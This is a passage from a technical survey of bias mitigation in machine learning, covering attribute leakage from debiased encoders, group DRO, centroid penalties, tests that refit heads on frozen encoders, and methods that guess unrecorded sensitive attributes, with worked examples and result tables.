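Retraining a head on balanced data does not change the encoder, so the corrected network still encodes gender as clearly as before. Researchers disagree about whether that is a problem.

### The two arguments

The argument for tolerating an encoded attribute is that a classifier affects people only through its decisions. A head need not use everything its features encode, as the balanced head in the two-feature example shows, and an auditor can check this by comparing error rates for men and women. If the decisions pass the check and the same head stays in use, the encoded attribute harms nobody.

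Removing the attribute from the features can also reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) calls fair features *effective* if they lack sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded, and *harmless* if they are as informative about the label as the input is. If ordinary training encodes only what helps to predict the label, features can't be both when training and test data follow the same distribution. In the two-feature example, dropping the attribute lowers overall accuracy from 91% to 84.1% while the correlation holds. But we can infer little about the worst group from a drop in average accuracy.

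The opposing argument is that the features can be used without the original head. One team may train an encoder on which many others fit heads, some users will train it further, and stored representations may leak. Suppose one team fits a balanced head on the two-feature example and gets 84.1% accuracy in every group. If a second team fits a least-squares head to the same features using data with the usual 90% correlation, accuracy on bias-conflicting samples falls back to 11.1%. This argument assumes that later users have biased data and don't correct for it.

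Some users group people directly from the features, without training a classification head. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) argues that if an attribute is one of the main axes of an embedding, any method that groups people by distance or density will also depend on that attribute.

Both sides can accept that encoding an attribute is different from using it. They disagree about how many classification heads will ever take the features as input.

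### Recovering what adversarial training seemed to remove

The standard warning against trusting "clean" features comes from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). The paper trained a small recurrent network on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the tweeter's race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing any of these attributes would be right 50% of the time.

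During training, the encoder learned to defeat a classifier called the adversary. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, so the attribute appeared to have been completely removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the *attacker*, with the same architecture as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
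|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, but the adversary's own score did not show how much. That score only shows that one particular adversary could not recover the attribute while it was still adjusting to the encoder. Larger adversaries and heavier weights helped in some settings but not others. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment features to 54.8%, but no version eliminated it.

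Part of this result did not hold up when Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). On held-out tweets from the same collection, the attacker still identified each attribute 53% to 54% of the time. Its accuracy for gender was 50.7% and 52.6% on two other collections of tweets, and it was at chance for both attributes on hotel reviews. Even without adversarial training, accuracy for age dropped from 67.9% to about 51% on other kinds of text. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attacker had mostly learned quirks of one sample.

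They didn't test race, however, and the original attacker had predicted race better on 166,000 new tweets (59.7%) than on the original ones. Their test also measures whether one attacker's rule carries over to new text, but someone with labelled examples of that text could train a new attacker, which might succeed where the old one failed.

### Hidden attributes and fair decisions

Elazar and Goldberg also give a reason to want features that hide the attribute. In an appendix, they set out to prove that such features guarantee demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity when the data is balanced.

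The proof works for demographic parity but not for the other two criteria. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 90% of tweets correctly in one dialect and 60% in the other, for happy and sad tweets alike. If half the tweets in each dialect are happy, the classifier labels half of them happy in each dialect. Its output reveals nothing about dialect, and neither would features that contained only this output. Yet the true-positive rates differ by 30 points. The proof shows that the sum of the true-positive and false-positive rates is the same for both groups, but then assumes that each rate is the same too. To guarantee equalised odds, the features would have to hide the attribute among samples with the same label.

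In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022), Shen, Han and colleagues, whose contrastive loss subtracts an attribute term from a label term, tested whether features that reveal less about an attribute lead to fairer predictions. They compared eight training methods on 100,000 tweets, where sentiment and dialect match 80% of the time, and on 257,000 biographies covering 28 professions. They ran each method five times. Each table cell gives the gap in true-positive rates in percentage points, then a non-linear attacker's accuracy in recovering dialect or gender.

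| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.8 / 87.9% | 14.9 / 98.0% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.4 / 86.7% | 11.4 / 97.6% |
| Three adversaries | 9.6 / 78.8% | 9.4 / 88.6% |
| Resampling (FairBatch) | 9.4 / 88.4% | 10.5 / 98.0% |
| Balancing the groups' losses (EOGLB) | 9.9 / 85.7% | 11.6 / 97.2% |
| Attribute supplied as an input (Gate) | 9.9 / 100% | 9.6 / 100% |
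| Contrastive, across all labels | 11.9 / 54.2% | 15.7 / 76.3% |
| Contrastive, within each label | 15.9 / 80.1% | 14.8 / 84.9% |

The correlation between hiding the attribute and deciding fairly was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. To calculate these figures, Shen and colleagues sorted the methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to the runs in each, and drew 20,000 random points per family. The extra points add no information, so each correlation rests on about five independent cases. With so few cases, even a correlation of 0.8 could be chance.

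The individual rows are better evidence. Gate trains on balanced data and deliberately adds the attribute to the features, so an attacker can always recover it. Yet Gate's decisions are among the fairest on both data sets. On the biographies, the contrastive loss across all labels hides gender best but has the largest fairness gap. So a head can make fair decisions from features that encode the attribute, and partly hiding the attribute doesn't guarantee fairness.

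*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) also concludes from several studies that the ease of recovering an attribute is largely uncorrelated with the fairness of a model's decisions and with two other common measures of bias.

### Replacing the head

The discussion so far concerns the head that was trained along with the features. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied what happens when a new head is trained on the same features. They first trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict professions from biographies. They then measured the correlation, across professions, between the share of women and the gap in true-positive rates between women and men. It was 0.76 with standard training and 0.32 with training on equal numbers of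 men and women in each profession.

Orgad and colleagues then froze the fairer encoder and trained a new linear head on the original, unbalanced data, and the correlation rose to 0.70. A probe had already found gender almost as easy to extract from the fairer encoder as from the standard one. They call such cases *superficial debiasing*.

The fix lasted better on a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped reduced the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. Retraining the head on the original data then widened the gap to 3.7. The probe had also found less gender information in the encoder on this task.

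Their comparison across models largely reconciles the two arguments. On the biographies, the ease of extracting gender explained about 5% of the variation in the total true-positive gap with the original heads, and about 45% with the new ones. Most of their other measures moved in the same direction, but the link weakened for the false-positive gap. What the features encode is therefore a poor predictor of bias in a head that has already been corrected, but a better one for uncorrected heads.

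### Group DRO

A larger and more recent test of this kind starts from group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Sagawa and colleagues developed the version in common use. Instead of the average loss over all samples, it minimises the average loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise, over all network weights, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The algorithm gives every group a weight. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network in proportion to them. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the updates.

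Group DRO needs strong regularisation. A large network can fit every training sample, and then all the group losses are close to zero and there is no worst group to improve. With ordinary settings on CelebA, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as standard training, 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, its worst-group accuracy reached 88.3%.

In the two-feature example, minimising the worst group's squared error over linear heads gives weights of 0.5 and 0, as balancing the data does. Group DRO can also change the encoder, but its objective depends only on the current head's losses. Once that head gives the attribute no weight, the objective no longer pushes the encoder to remove the attribute from the features.

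Earlier evidence suggested that this happens in real networks too. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) to refit the last layer of many networks on balanced data. Networks with standard training then did about as well as those trained with group DRO, so most of group DRO's advantage had been in the last layer.

### BiasFlow's penalty

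Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, combine a test of frozen encoders with a penalty meant to improve them. Write μ(c, a) for the average representation, or *centroid*, of the samples with label c and attribute value a. For C labels and d features, the penalty is

L_centroid = (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖² / d

The training loss is the usual loss plus λ times this penalty, with λ = 20 in most experiments. If the task is to recognise blond hair, the penalty pulls the average features of blond men towards those of blond women, and does the same for people with other hair colours. FairKL's first-moment form has the same aim.

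Centroids are hard to estimate for rare groups. The method uses a group's average from the current batch only if the batch has at least two of its members. Otherwise it uses a stored running average, through which no gradient flows. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set, so about 70% of random batches of 128 contain fewer than two. In those batches, the penalty can move the blond women's features towards an old average of the blond men's, but it can't move the blond men's features towards the women's.

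In the two-feature example, the centroids for each label are 6 apart, so the penalty is 36/2 = 18. As with FairKL, an encoder can shrink the attribute's feature to a tenth of its size, which reduces the penalty to 0.18, but a refitted head can undo the shrinking. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty depends on scale, and that matching averages does not match whole distributions or erase the attribute, so they treat the fresh-head test as their main evidence.

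### A fresh head on a frozen encoder

One test used ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA to recognise blond hair, with gender as the bias attribute. Each encoder was frozen, and a new linear head was trained on the ordinary, biased training data. A separate linear probe was trained to predict gender.

The group DRO network had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own head but only 40.7% with the fresh head, almost the same as an encoder from standard training (40.0%). Adding the centroid penalty to group DRO raised the fresh head's worst-group accuracy to 64.1%.

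The table shows all six training methods, with the penalty's effect after each arrow. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice give more weight to samples that a biased network gets wrong, and DebiAN uses a second network to discover biases and then unlearn them. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training method | Worst group, fresh head | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.0% → 44.6% | 93.2% → 80.0% |
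| Learning from Failure | 44.8% → 60.0% | 90.6% → 61.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 36.5% → 42.2% | 93.4% → 86.6% |
| DFR | 42.2% → 44.4% | 91.9% → 67.5% |
| DebiAN | 45.4% → 52.6% | 92.8% → 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 40.7% → 64.1% | 92.5% → 72.2% |

This strongly supports the second argument. Without the penalty, none of the five remedies in the table protects a later user much more than standard training does. The penalty clearly helps with group DRO and Learning from Failure. For standard training and DFR, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

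The drop from 86.3% to 40.7% may not be entirely due to gender. Deng and colleagues point out that the original and fresh heads also differ in how they were optimised and in their margins. However, their appendix overstates the penalty's effect when it claims that the penalty prevents any head from exploiting the attribute. On the encoder trained with group DRO and the penalty, a head fitted to biased data scored about 20 points lower than one fitted to balanced data, which reached 84.4%.

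The probe's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 72.2%, so gender is harder to recover but not hidden. About 61% of the people in CelebA's test set are women, so a probe that always predicts "woman" would score 61%. The penalty removed about two thirds of the probe's advantage over that baseline.

It may have removed less than that. With Learning from Failure and the penalty, the probe averaged 61.4% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so in at least one run it did clearly worse than always answering "woman", which a well-fitted probe wouldn't do. Deng and colleagues trained both the probes and the fresh heads by stochastic gradient descent, which is slow to use a feature that has been scaled down. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shrinking the gender signal, and a head fitted to standardised features could recover that signal, though they did not test this.

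The probe is also a poor substitute for the fresh head. With the penalty, gender is harder to recover from the DFR encoder (67.5%) than from the group DRO encoder (72.2%), but the fresh head does far worse on the DFR encoder (44.4% against 64.1%). Even when the concern is reuse, it is therefore better to train the kind of head that later users will train than to rely on a probe.

### Continued training

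Many users train an encoder further rather than freezing it. Deng and colleagues imitated this by training each complete network in the standard way for another 30 passes over the biased data.

| Training method | Before | After | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9% | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 42.8% | 44.8% |
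| DFR | 80.6% | 43.7% | 63.5% |
| DebiAN | 64.4% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 42.6% | 44.4% |

Almost all of the protection is lost once the encoder's own weights can change. This happened even to group DRO with the penalty, which had started at 88.0% and whose encoder best resisted a fresh head. Park and colleagues' contrastive encoder also lost most of its advantage in the one experiment where they unfroze it.

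DFR with the penalty is the exception, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 12.7 points. The result is also hard to explain, because DFR takes its encoder from standard training and changes only the head. Its encoder should therefore behave much like the one in the first row, which kept nothing. Until someone repeats the experiment with more runs, the result is weak evidence that the penalty's effect can survive further training.

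### A different task, and what else the penalty removes

Deng and colleagues also tested the frozen encoders on smile recognition, a task the encoders weren't trained on. With group DRO, the penalty raised the worst-group accuracy of a new head from 74.0% to 79.6% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 9.5 points to 5.5. Standard training and DFR also improved, though DFR lost 1.5 points of overall accuracy. With the other three methods, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

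Even without the penalty, accuracy on smiles was at least 71% for the worst group with every encoder. Reusing features that encode gender therefore did much less harm here than for blond hair, where the fresh heads scored near 40%. The risk depends on how much using the attribute helps a head fit the new task's data.

The penalty also removes information that other users may want. The next table shows how accurately linear probes predict other traits from the group DRO encoder. The second column is the strength of each trait's correlation with gender, from 0 to 1.

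| Trait | Correlation with gender | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.79 | 88.4% | 67.8% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | 85.5% | 70.2% |
| Attractive | 0.30 | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Mouth open | 0.10 | 74.2% | 73.9% |

Accuracy falls most on traits correlated with gender, as expected, but it also falls on others. With DebiAN, the penalty reduced accuracy on open mouths by 13.2 points, and with DFR it reduced accuracy on black hair by 9.9 points. For a few traits, such as narrow eyes and pale skin, accuracy was almost the same with every encoder, probably because the probes always gave the more common answer. If so, their accuracy would stay the same even if the penalty had removed information about those traits.

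### The missing comparisons

Deng and colleagues say that aligning groups within each label is an old idea and that they can't claim to do it better than others. They didn't run EnD, LEACE or *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. Their comparison also omits Correct-N-Contrast, which pairs samples of the same class contrastively without recorded attributes, and SCER, a 2026 method that also builds its penalty from group averages.

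Park and colleagues' contrastive loss also belongs on this list. In their main experiments, they essentially ran the fresh-head test by freezing the encoder and fitting an ordinary classifier on biased data, and most of the fairness gap disappeared. But they used a different task and measure, and their smallest group was much larger, so it's unclear which method would protect later users better.

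### One classifier or many heads

For a single classifier whose head stays fixed, the first argument holds. The Gate results show that decisions can be about as fair as any tested method makes them while the attribute is fully recoverable from the features, so an auditor should examine the decisions. This applies only if the head is never retrained. A company that refits the last layer on new data every few months is reusing its features, and each refit can bring the bias back.

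When many people fit heads on shared features, it matters that the features still encode the attribute, but mainly for people who can't correct their own heads. On the group DRO encoder, a head fitted to balanced data had a worst-group accuracy of 81.3% without the centroid penalty and 84.4% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A team that knows the sensitive attribute can therefore leave the encoder alone and fit the head to balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. Cleaning the encoder is worthwhile if its owner has recorded the attribute and its users haven't, and if those users can do without traits correlated with the attribute.

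Users who train the whole network further face the same risk, but the available cleaning methods offer them little protection, so they have to correct for bias during their own training.

Leaked representations are a separate case because the harm is that someone can recover the attribute itself, which fair decisions don't prevent. Any probe gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could learn. According to an impossibility theorem in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), encoders that add no random noise can't be expected to remove the attribute completely. Anyone who stores representations of people should therefore protect them as carefully as the sensitive attributes themselves.

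## Can the attribute be guessed when nobody recorded it?

A team can balance its data only if it knows everyone's sensitive attribute. Pairing and projection also require these labels. RNF uses them to identify which high earners are women, and LEACE uses them to compute the covariance between the features and gender. Such labels are rarely available in practice, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Collecting them can also raise legal problems, since EU data protection law restricts the processing of data on race and health, among other traits.

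Many researchers work with a guessed value, called a *proxy attribute*. Most guess it from the behaviour of a biased network. If a network relies on gender to predict a label, it does badly on people who don't fit the correlation between the two, so its mistakes help to identify those people.

### A network trained to be biased

Most later work takes this idea from Learning from Failure. Nam and colleagues noticed that a network's loss on bias-aligned samples quickly drops to almost zero, while its loss on bias-conflicting samples rises before it falls. This happens when the attribute is easier to learn than the label. If the attribute is harder to learn, the two loss curves are almost indistinguishable, so they can't be used to guess it.

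To make the difference larger, they train one network to be as biased as possible, using the *generalised cross-entropy* loss:

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the network's probability for the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches the ordinary loss, −log p. For any q, its gradient is the gradient of −log p multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.6, a sample with p = 0.9 keeps 94% of its ordinary gradient, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 25%. Samples with high p therefore have relatively more influence on training, and most of them follow the correlation.

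A second network trains at the same time, and each sample's weight in its loss is

L_biased/(L_biased + L_second)

where the two terms are the ordinary losses of the two networks on that sample. If the losses are 3 and 1, the sample gets a weight of 0.75. If they are 0.01 and 0.5, it gets 0.02.

On coloured digits where 99.5% of the training images were bias-aligned, this method raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the recorded colours, reached 59.7%. On CelebA, the method raised accuracy on bias-conflicting photographs from 52.5% to 81.2% for hair colour, close to group DRO's 83.4%. For heavy makeup, accuracy rose only from 33.8% to 45.5%.

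The method needs the special loss. With 99% of the digits bias-aligned, it reached 74.0% accuracy, but only 49.9% when the first network trained with the ordinary loss, no better than standard training (50.3%). A network trained with the ordinary loss also partly learns the digits, so its losses don't reliably identify the images that go against the correlation.

### How RNF guesses the attribute

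Du and colleagues also train a biased network with generalised cross-entropy, then split each class by the network's confidence. Among high earners, they label the people with confident predictions as men and the rest as women. Among low earners, they do the reverse.

On Adult, the biased network's average probability for the correct label was 0.078 higher for men than for women among high earners, and 0.113 higher for women among low earners. On MEPS, the corresponding differences between white and non-white people were 0.128 and 0.075. These differences are in the right direction but small on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guesses are probably wrong for many people.

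The two-feature example shows how errors arise. A logistic teacher scores each sample by 2z₁ + 2.197a. Among samples with y = +1, the average score is 4.197 for bias-aligned samples and −0.197 for bias-conflicting ones, both with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies 86.4% of each group correctly. But bias-aligned samples are nine times as common, so they make up 59% of those it labels bias-conflicting. A more biased teacher would give less weight to z₁ and separate the two groups better, which is the purpose of generalised cross-entropy.

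Du and colleagues tested the guesses on MEPS by replacing them with worse ones, keeping the other settings the same:

| Source of the attribute | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Signed odds sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 86.2% | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| Network biased with generalised cross-entropy | 83.9% | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| Network with the ordinary loss | 84.2% | 0.936 | −0.128 |
| Random labels | 85.6% | 0.902 | −0.163 |

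Random labels gave 37% of the improvement in the parity ratio and 42% of the improvement in the odds sum. Du and colleagues explain that some randomly chosen pairs still contain one white and one non-white person.

That explanation is incomplete, at least for a linear head. Suppose we average random pairs with the same label in the two-feature example and fit a least-squares head to the recorded labels. Averaging halves the spread within each label in every direction, so the head's two weights keep the same ratio and its decisions don't change. A head fitted to the teacher's scores doesn't change either. The improvement would have to come from the smoothness penalty, which still reduces the attribute's weight because 18% of the random pairs differ in the attribute.

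Random labels also lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for the best guesses, and improved both fairness measures more per point of accuracy lost. Random labels with a stronger smoothness penalty might therefore have done as well as the guesses. Du and colleagues tested only one setting, so their results can't rule this out.

### Guessed pairs for contrastive training and mixup

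Contrastive methods can use a standard network's predictions in place of the attribute. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, first train a regularised standard network and record its predictions. They get better results if they cluster its features and use the clusters as predictions. A second network then trains with the classification loss and a contrastive loss, in which

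- positives have the anchor's label but a different prediction;
- negatives have a different label but the anchor's prediction.

If the first network predicts income mostly from gender, a high-earning man's positive examples are mainly high-earning women, and his negative examples are mainly low-earning men. When gender is recorded, FSCL also uses low-earning men as his negative examples.

A theorem supports the method. For each label, it bounds how far the loss in the worst group can exceed the average loss. With high probability,

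excess loss ≤ k‖W‖A + M√(8 log(m/δ)/n)

Here, A is the average distance between the representations of samples from different groups with that label, and ‖W‖ is the size of the head's weights. The constant k limits how fast the loss changes with the head's scores, and M is the largest possible loss. The number of groups with that label is m, the size of the smallest of these groups is n, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

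Because the bound includes ‖W‖, an encoder can't improve it just by shrinking a feature that the head then scales back up. For small groups, though, the second term is too large for the bound to be useful. With 56 waterbirds on land, two groups and a 5% chance of failure, that term is 0.73M.

The experiments are more persuasive. Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, the best earlier method without training attributes. Averaged over the benchmarks, Correct-N-Contrast scored 0.9 points below group DRO when it used guessed attributes and 0.9 points above when it used recorded ones, so guessing seems to lower its score by about two points.

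*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies mixup to *contradicting pairs*. It pairs each sample with either the least similar sample that has the same label or the most similar sample that has a different label. It measures similarity in a network that is deliberately biased by a contrastive loss that gives extra weight to pairs that are already close. The mixture contains more of the partner than of the original and takes the partner's label, since the partner is more likely to be bias-conflicting.

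The SelecMix paper measured how well a linear classifier could recover the bias attribute from SelecMix's biased network. On artificially biased images, the classifier was right 95.5% of the time when 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting and 87.3% when 5% were. For the biased network from Learning from Failure, its accuracy was 77.4% and 55.6%. On a set of faces where age correlates with gender, accuracy was only 59.1% for SelecMix and 51.1% for Learning from Failure.

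Even so, SelecMix raised accuracy on those faces from 56.2% to 71.6% with guessed genders, and only slightly more, to 75.0%, with recorded ones. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, accuracy was about the same with guessed attributes (41.9%) as with recorded ones (41.7%). A method can evidently benefit from guesses that identify the attribute poorly, perhaps because it only needs a suitable partner to mix with each sample.

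### Splitting classes by distance

A newer method uses the positions of samples in feature space and doesn't need a second, biased network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, call it Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF). It keeps the encoder frozen and has four steps:

1. Compute the average representation, or centre, of each class. Samples closer to another class's centre than to their own form the guessed minority, and the rest form the majority.
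2. Average the minority's representations and the majority's representations separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. This is the class's neutralised centre.
3. Learn one linear map for all classes that brings samples close to their neutralised centres. It treats each channel of the representation separately: t(z) = w(z − b) + b.
4. Refit the head on mapped features, with equal numbers of majority samples and of minority samples that the map has moved back to their own class.

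Like RNF, NSF gives both groups equal weight when averaging, however few samples the minority has. But it averages whole groups instead of pairs, and it changes the features that the head receives.

The split works only if the bias is strong enough. Suppose the label's feature is y, the attribute's feature is Ba, and label and attribute agree with probability ρ. Li and colleagues prove that distance separates the two attribute values within each class if 1 − (2ρ − 1)²B⁴ < 0, which simplifies to

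(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

The two-feature example has ρ = 0.9 and B = 3, so the left side is 7.2 and the condition holds easily. The centres are (1, 2.4) for y = +1 and (−1, −2.4) for y = −1. Without noise, a bias-conflicting sample with y = +1 is at (1, −3). Its squared distance is 29.16 to its own class's centre and 4.36 to the other, so NSF assigns it to the minority. A bias-aligned sample at (1, 3) has squared distances of 0.36 and 33.16, so it stays in the majority. The midpoint of the two groups is (1, 0), and the map learns to set the second channel to zero.

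Li and colleagues' proof puts noise only in channels that carry neither label nor attribute. In the example, the noise is in the label's own feature, which makes the strength of the bias matter more:

| Attribute's feature | (2ρ − 1)B² | Conflicting samples flagged | Aligned samples flagged | Conflicting share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 7.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| a | 0.8 | 42.1% | 3.6% | 57% |
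| 0.3a | 0.072 | 17.7% | 14.2% | 12% |

In the last row, the guess is almost useless, since bias-conflicting samples make up 10% of the data anyway. Yet a least-squares head is equally biased in all three rows, because it compensates for the scale of the feature. NSF can therefore miss a bias that does as much harm as one with a larger feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases are a limitation, but "weak" here refers to the size of the feature, not the harm it causes.

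The map can remove an attribute cleanly only if the channels that encode it encode nothing else. If every channel mixes gender with income, shrinking a channel removes some of both.

On real data, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA, from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments, and from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI. On CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays labelled ill or not ill, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%. Average accuracy fell by 1.7 points on Waterbirds and by five to eight points on CelebA, CivilComments and CheXpert.

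NSF depends more on its guesses than RNF seemed to. When Li and colleagues replaced the two parts of each class with random samples while learning the map on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%. In a separate test, the map alone reached 87.9%, balanced sampling alone 86.9%, and both together 91.4%. So balancing the guessed groups achieves most of the improvement even without neutralised features, as supporters of balanced data would expect.

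### Guesses from several encoders

If the attribute is hard to detect in the features of the network being corrected (the target), it may be clearer in another network's features. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), largely by the same team, uses this idea in a method called CHORD. The candidate splits come from several sources, or *views*: the target, frozen encoders that other people trained for other purposes (including CLIP and DINO for images), and sometimes a whitened version of the target's features.

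Every view splits each class with NSF's distance rule. CHORD then tests each split in the target's features:

1. Compute neutralised centres from the two parts of each class, and learn a per-channel map towards them.
2. Take the samples that both the view and the target place in the minority.
3. Keep those that the map moves back to their own class. These are the *reversal samples*.

A split unrelated to the target's bias should produce few reversal samples. CHORD then weights the reversal samples to refit the head. Within each view, every class gets the same total weight. If a view has 40 reversal samples in one class and 10 in the other, each of the 40 gets a weight of 1/80 and each of the 10 gets 1/20. CHORD averages these weights over the views, so a sample identified in several views ends up with more weight.

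The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last two methods use recorded attributes.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% | 31.2% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% | – |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% | 70.2% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 71.4% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | – |
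| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 74.5% |

CHORD averages 84.5% over the first four data sets. Evidential Alignment, the best earlier method that works without recorded attributes, averages 82.8%, and NSF and group DRO both average 82.0%.

On CivilComments, four recent methods that guess the attribute, including NSF and CHORD, score about 80%, while the older methods score about 70% whether or not they use recorded attributes. Guessing the attribute shouldn't work ten points better than knowing it, so the two sets of results may define the groups differently and may not be comparable. On the other three data sets, CHORD averages 85.8%, about the same as group DRO (86.0%) and DFR (85.3%), which know the attribute.

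It also improved emotion recognition in speech. On CREMA-D, which has 7,442 recordings of actors, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 67.0%, averaged over five ways of grouping the speakers. On a second dataset, MEAD, it rose from 48.4% to 52.8%. Group DRO did slightly worse than standard training on both, but Li and colleagues hadn't tuned it.

Experiments on CelebA suggest that the extra encoders add useful information. With the target's features alone, worst-group accuracy was 84.3%, and adding any one of six encoders raised it to between 86.3% and 87.8%. Treating the reversal samples from all views equally gave 86.8%, and weighting them gave the full 89.1%. Replacing all six encoders' splits with random ones lowered accuracy to 75.3%, well below the result with the target alone. Accuracy averaged 88.6% across three separately trained target networks, so the result doesn't depend on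 one particular network.

However, CHORD can use the other encoders to clean up the target's noisy guess but not to add samples to it, because a reversal sample must already be in the target's own minority. In the two-feature example with 0.3a, that minority contains only 17.7% of the bias-conflicting samples, so CHORD can't find the rest.

### Hard and mislabelled samples

The main objection to guessing is that a network can get a sample wrong for reasons other than bias. The photograph may be blurred, the person unusual, or the label wrong. Hwang and colleagues note that mislabelled samples are hard to distinguish from bias-conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves to those of networks trained on wrong labels, which also learn the common pattern first and memorise the exceptions later.

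Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, contains mislabelled images, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy, which looks for clusters in explanations of a network's predictions, and found that its guesses for minority groups were sometimes only 20% accurate. The study suggests that the few minority samples in complex data may be too varied to form a recognisable cluster.

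A small rate of wrong labels can do a lot of damage. Suppose the two-feature example has 900 bias-aligned people and 100 bias-conflicting people, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 45 mislabelled people from the larger group appear to go against the correlation, alongside the 95 correctly labelled people who do. Almost a third of the apparent minority is mislabelled, and balancing gives this apparent minority half the total weight.

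Recording the attribute wouldn't stop mislabelled samples from getting extra weight. A landbird photographed on land but labelled a waterbird would be recorded as "waterbird on land", a minority group, so group DRO and DFR would also give it extra weight. Recording the attribute does prevent confusion between minority samples and correctly labelled samples that are merely hard.

Such confusion may do little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags images according to a trained network's sensitivity to perturbed inputs. On Waterbirds, it flagged about twice as many images as there were in the minority groups, yet retraining with the guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered majority-group accuracy by only one or two points. The paper argues that missing a minority sample matters more than flagging a majority one, since extra weight on a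 sample the network already classifies correctly does little harm. This result comes from one run on one data set, and the argument doesn't cover mislabelled samples, where extra weight trains the head to give the wrong answer.

The check in NSF and CHORD addresses more of the objection because it tests whether a sample still looks wrong after the map has removed the suspected attribute. In the example with wrong labels, all 140 apparent minority samples are initially flagged. Once the second feature is removed, a sample returns to its recorded class if its first feature agrees with the recorded label. This happens for 84.1% of the 95 correctly labelled samples and 15.9% of the 45 mislabelled ones. The check therefore keeps about 80 of the former and seven of the latter, which reduces the share of wrong labels from 32% to 8%. However, it also discards about 15 real minority samples whose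 first feature is misleading, and the head may need these hard cases.

CHORD's check can raise accuracy. In an experiment on CelebA, Li and colleagues split the classes by the standard network's errors instead of by distances. Balancing the two parts directly gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.4%, lower than standard training. Running the same split through CHORD's check and map gave 82.3%, and adding splits based on other encoders' errors gave 84.5%. In another test, which added one CLIP view to the target and randomised its split, accuracy was 77.1% without the check and 83.4% with it.

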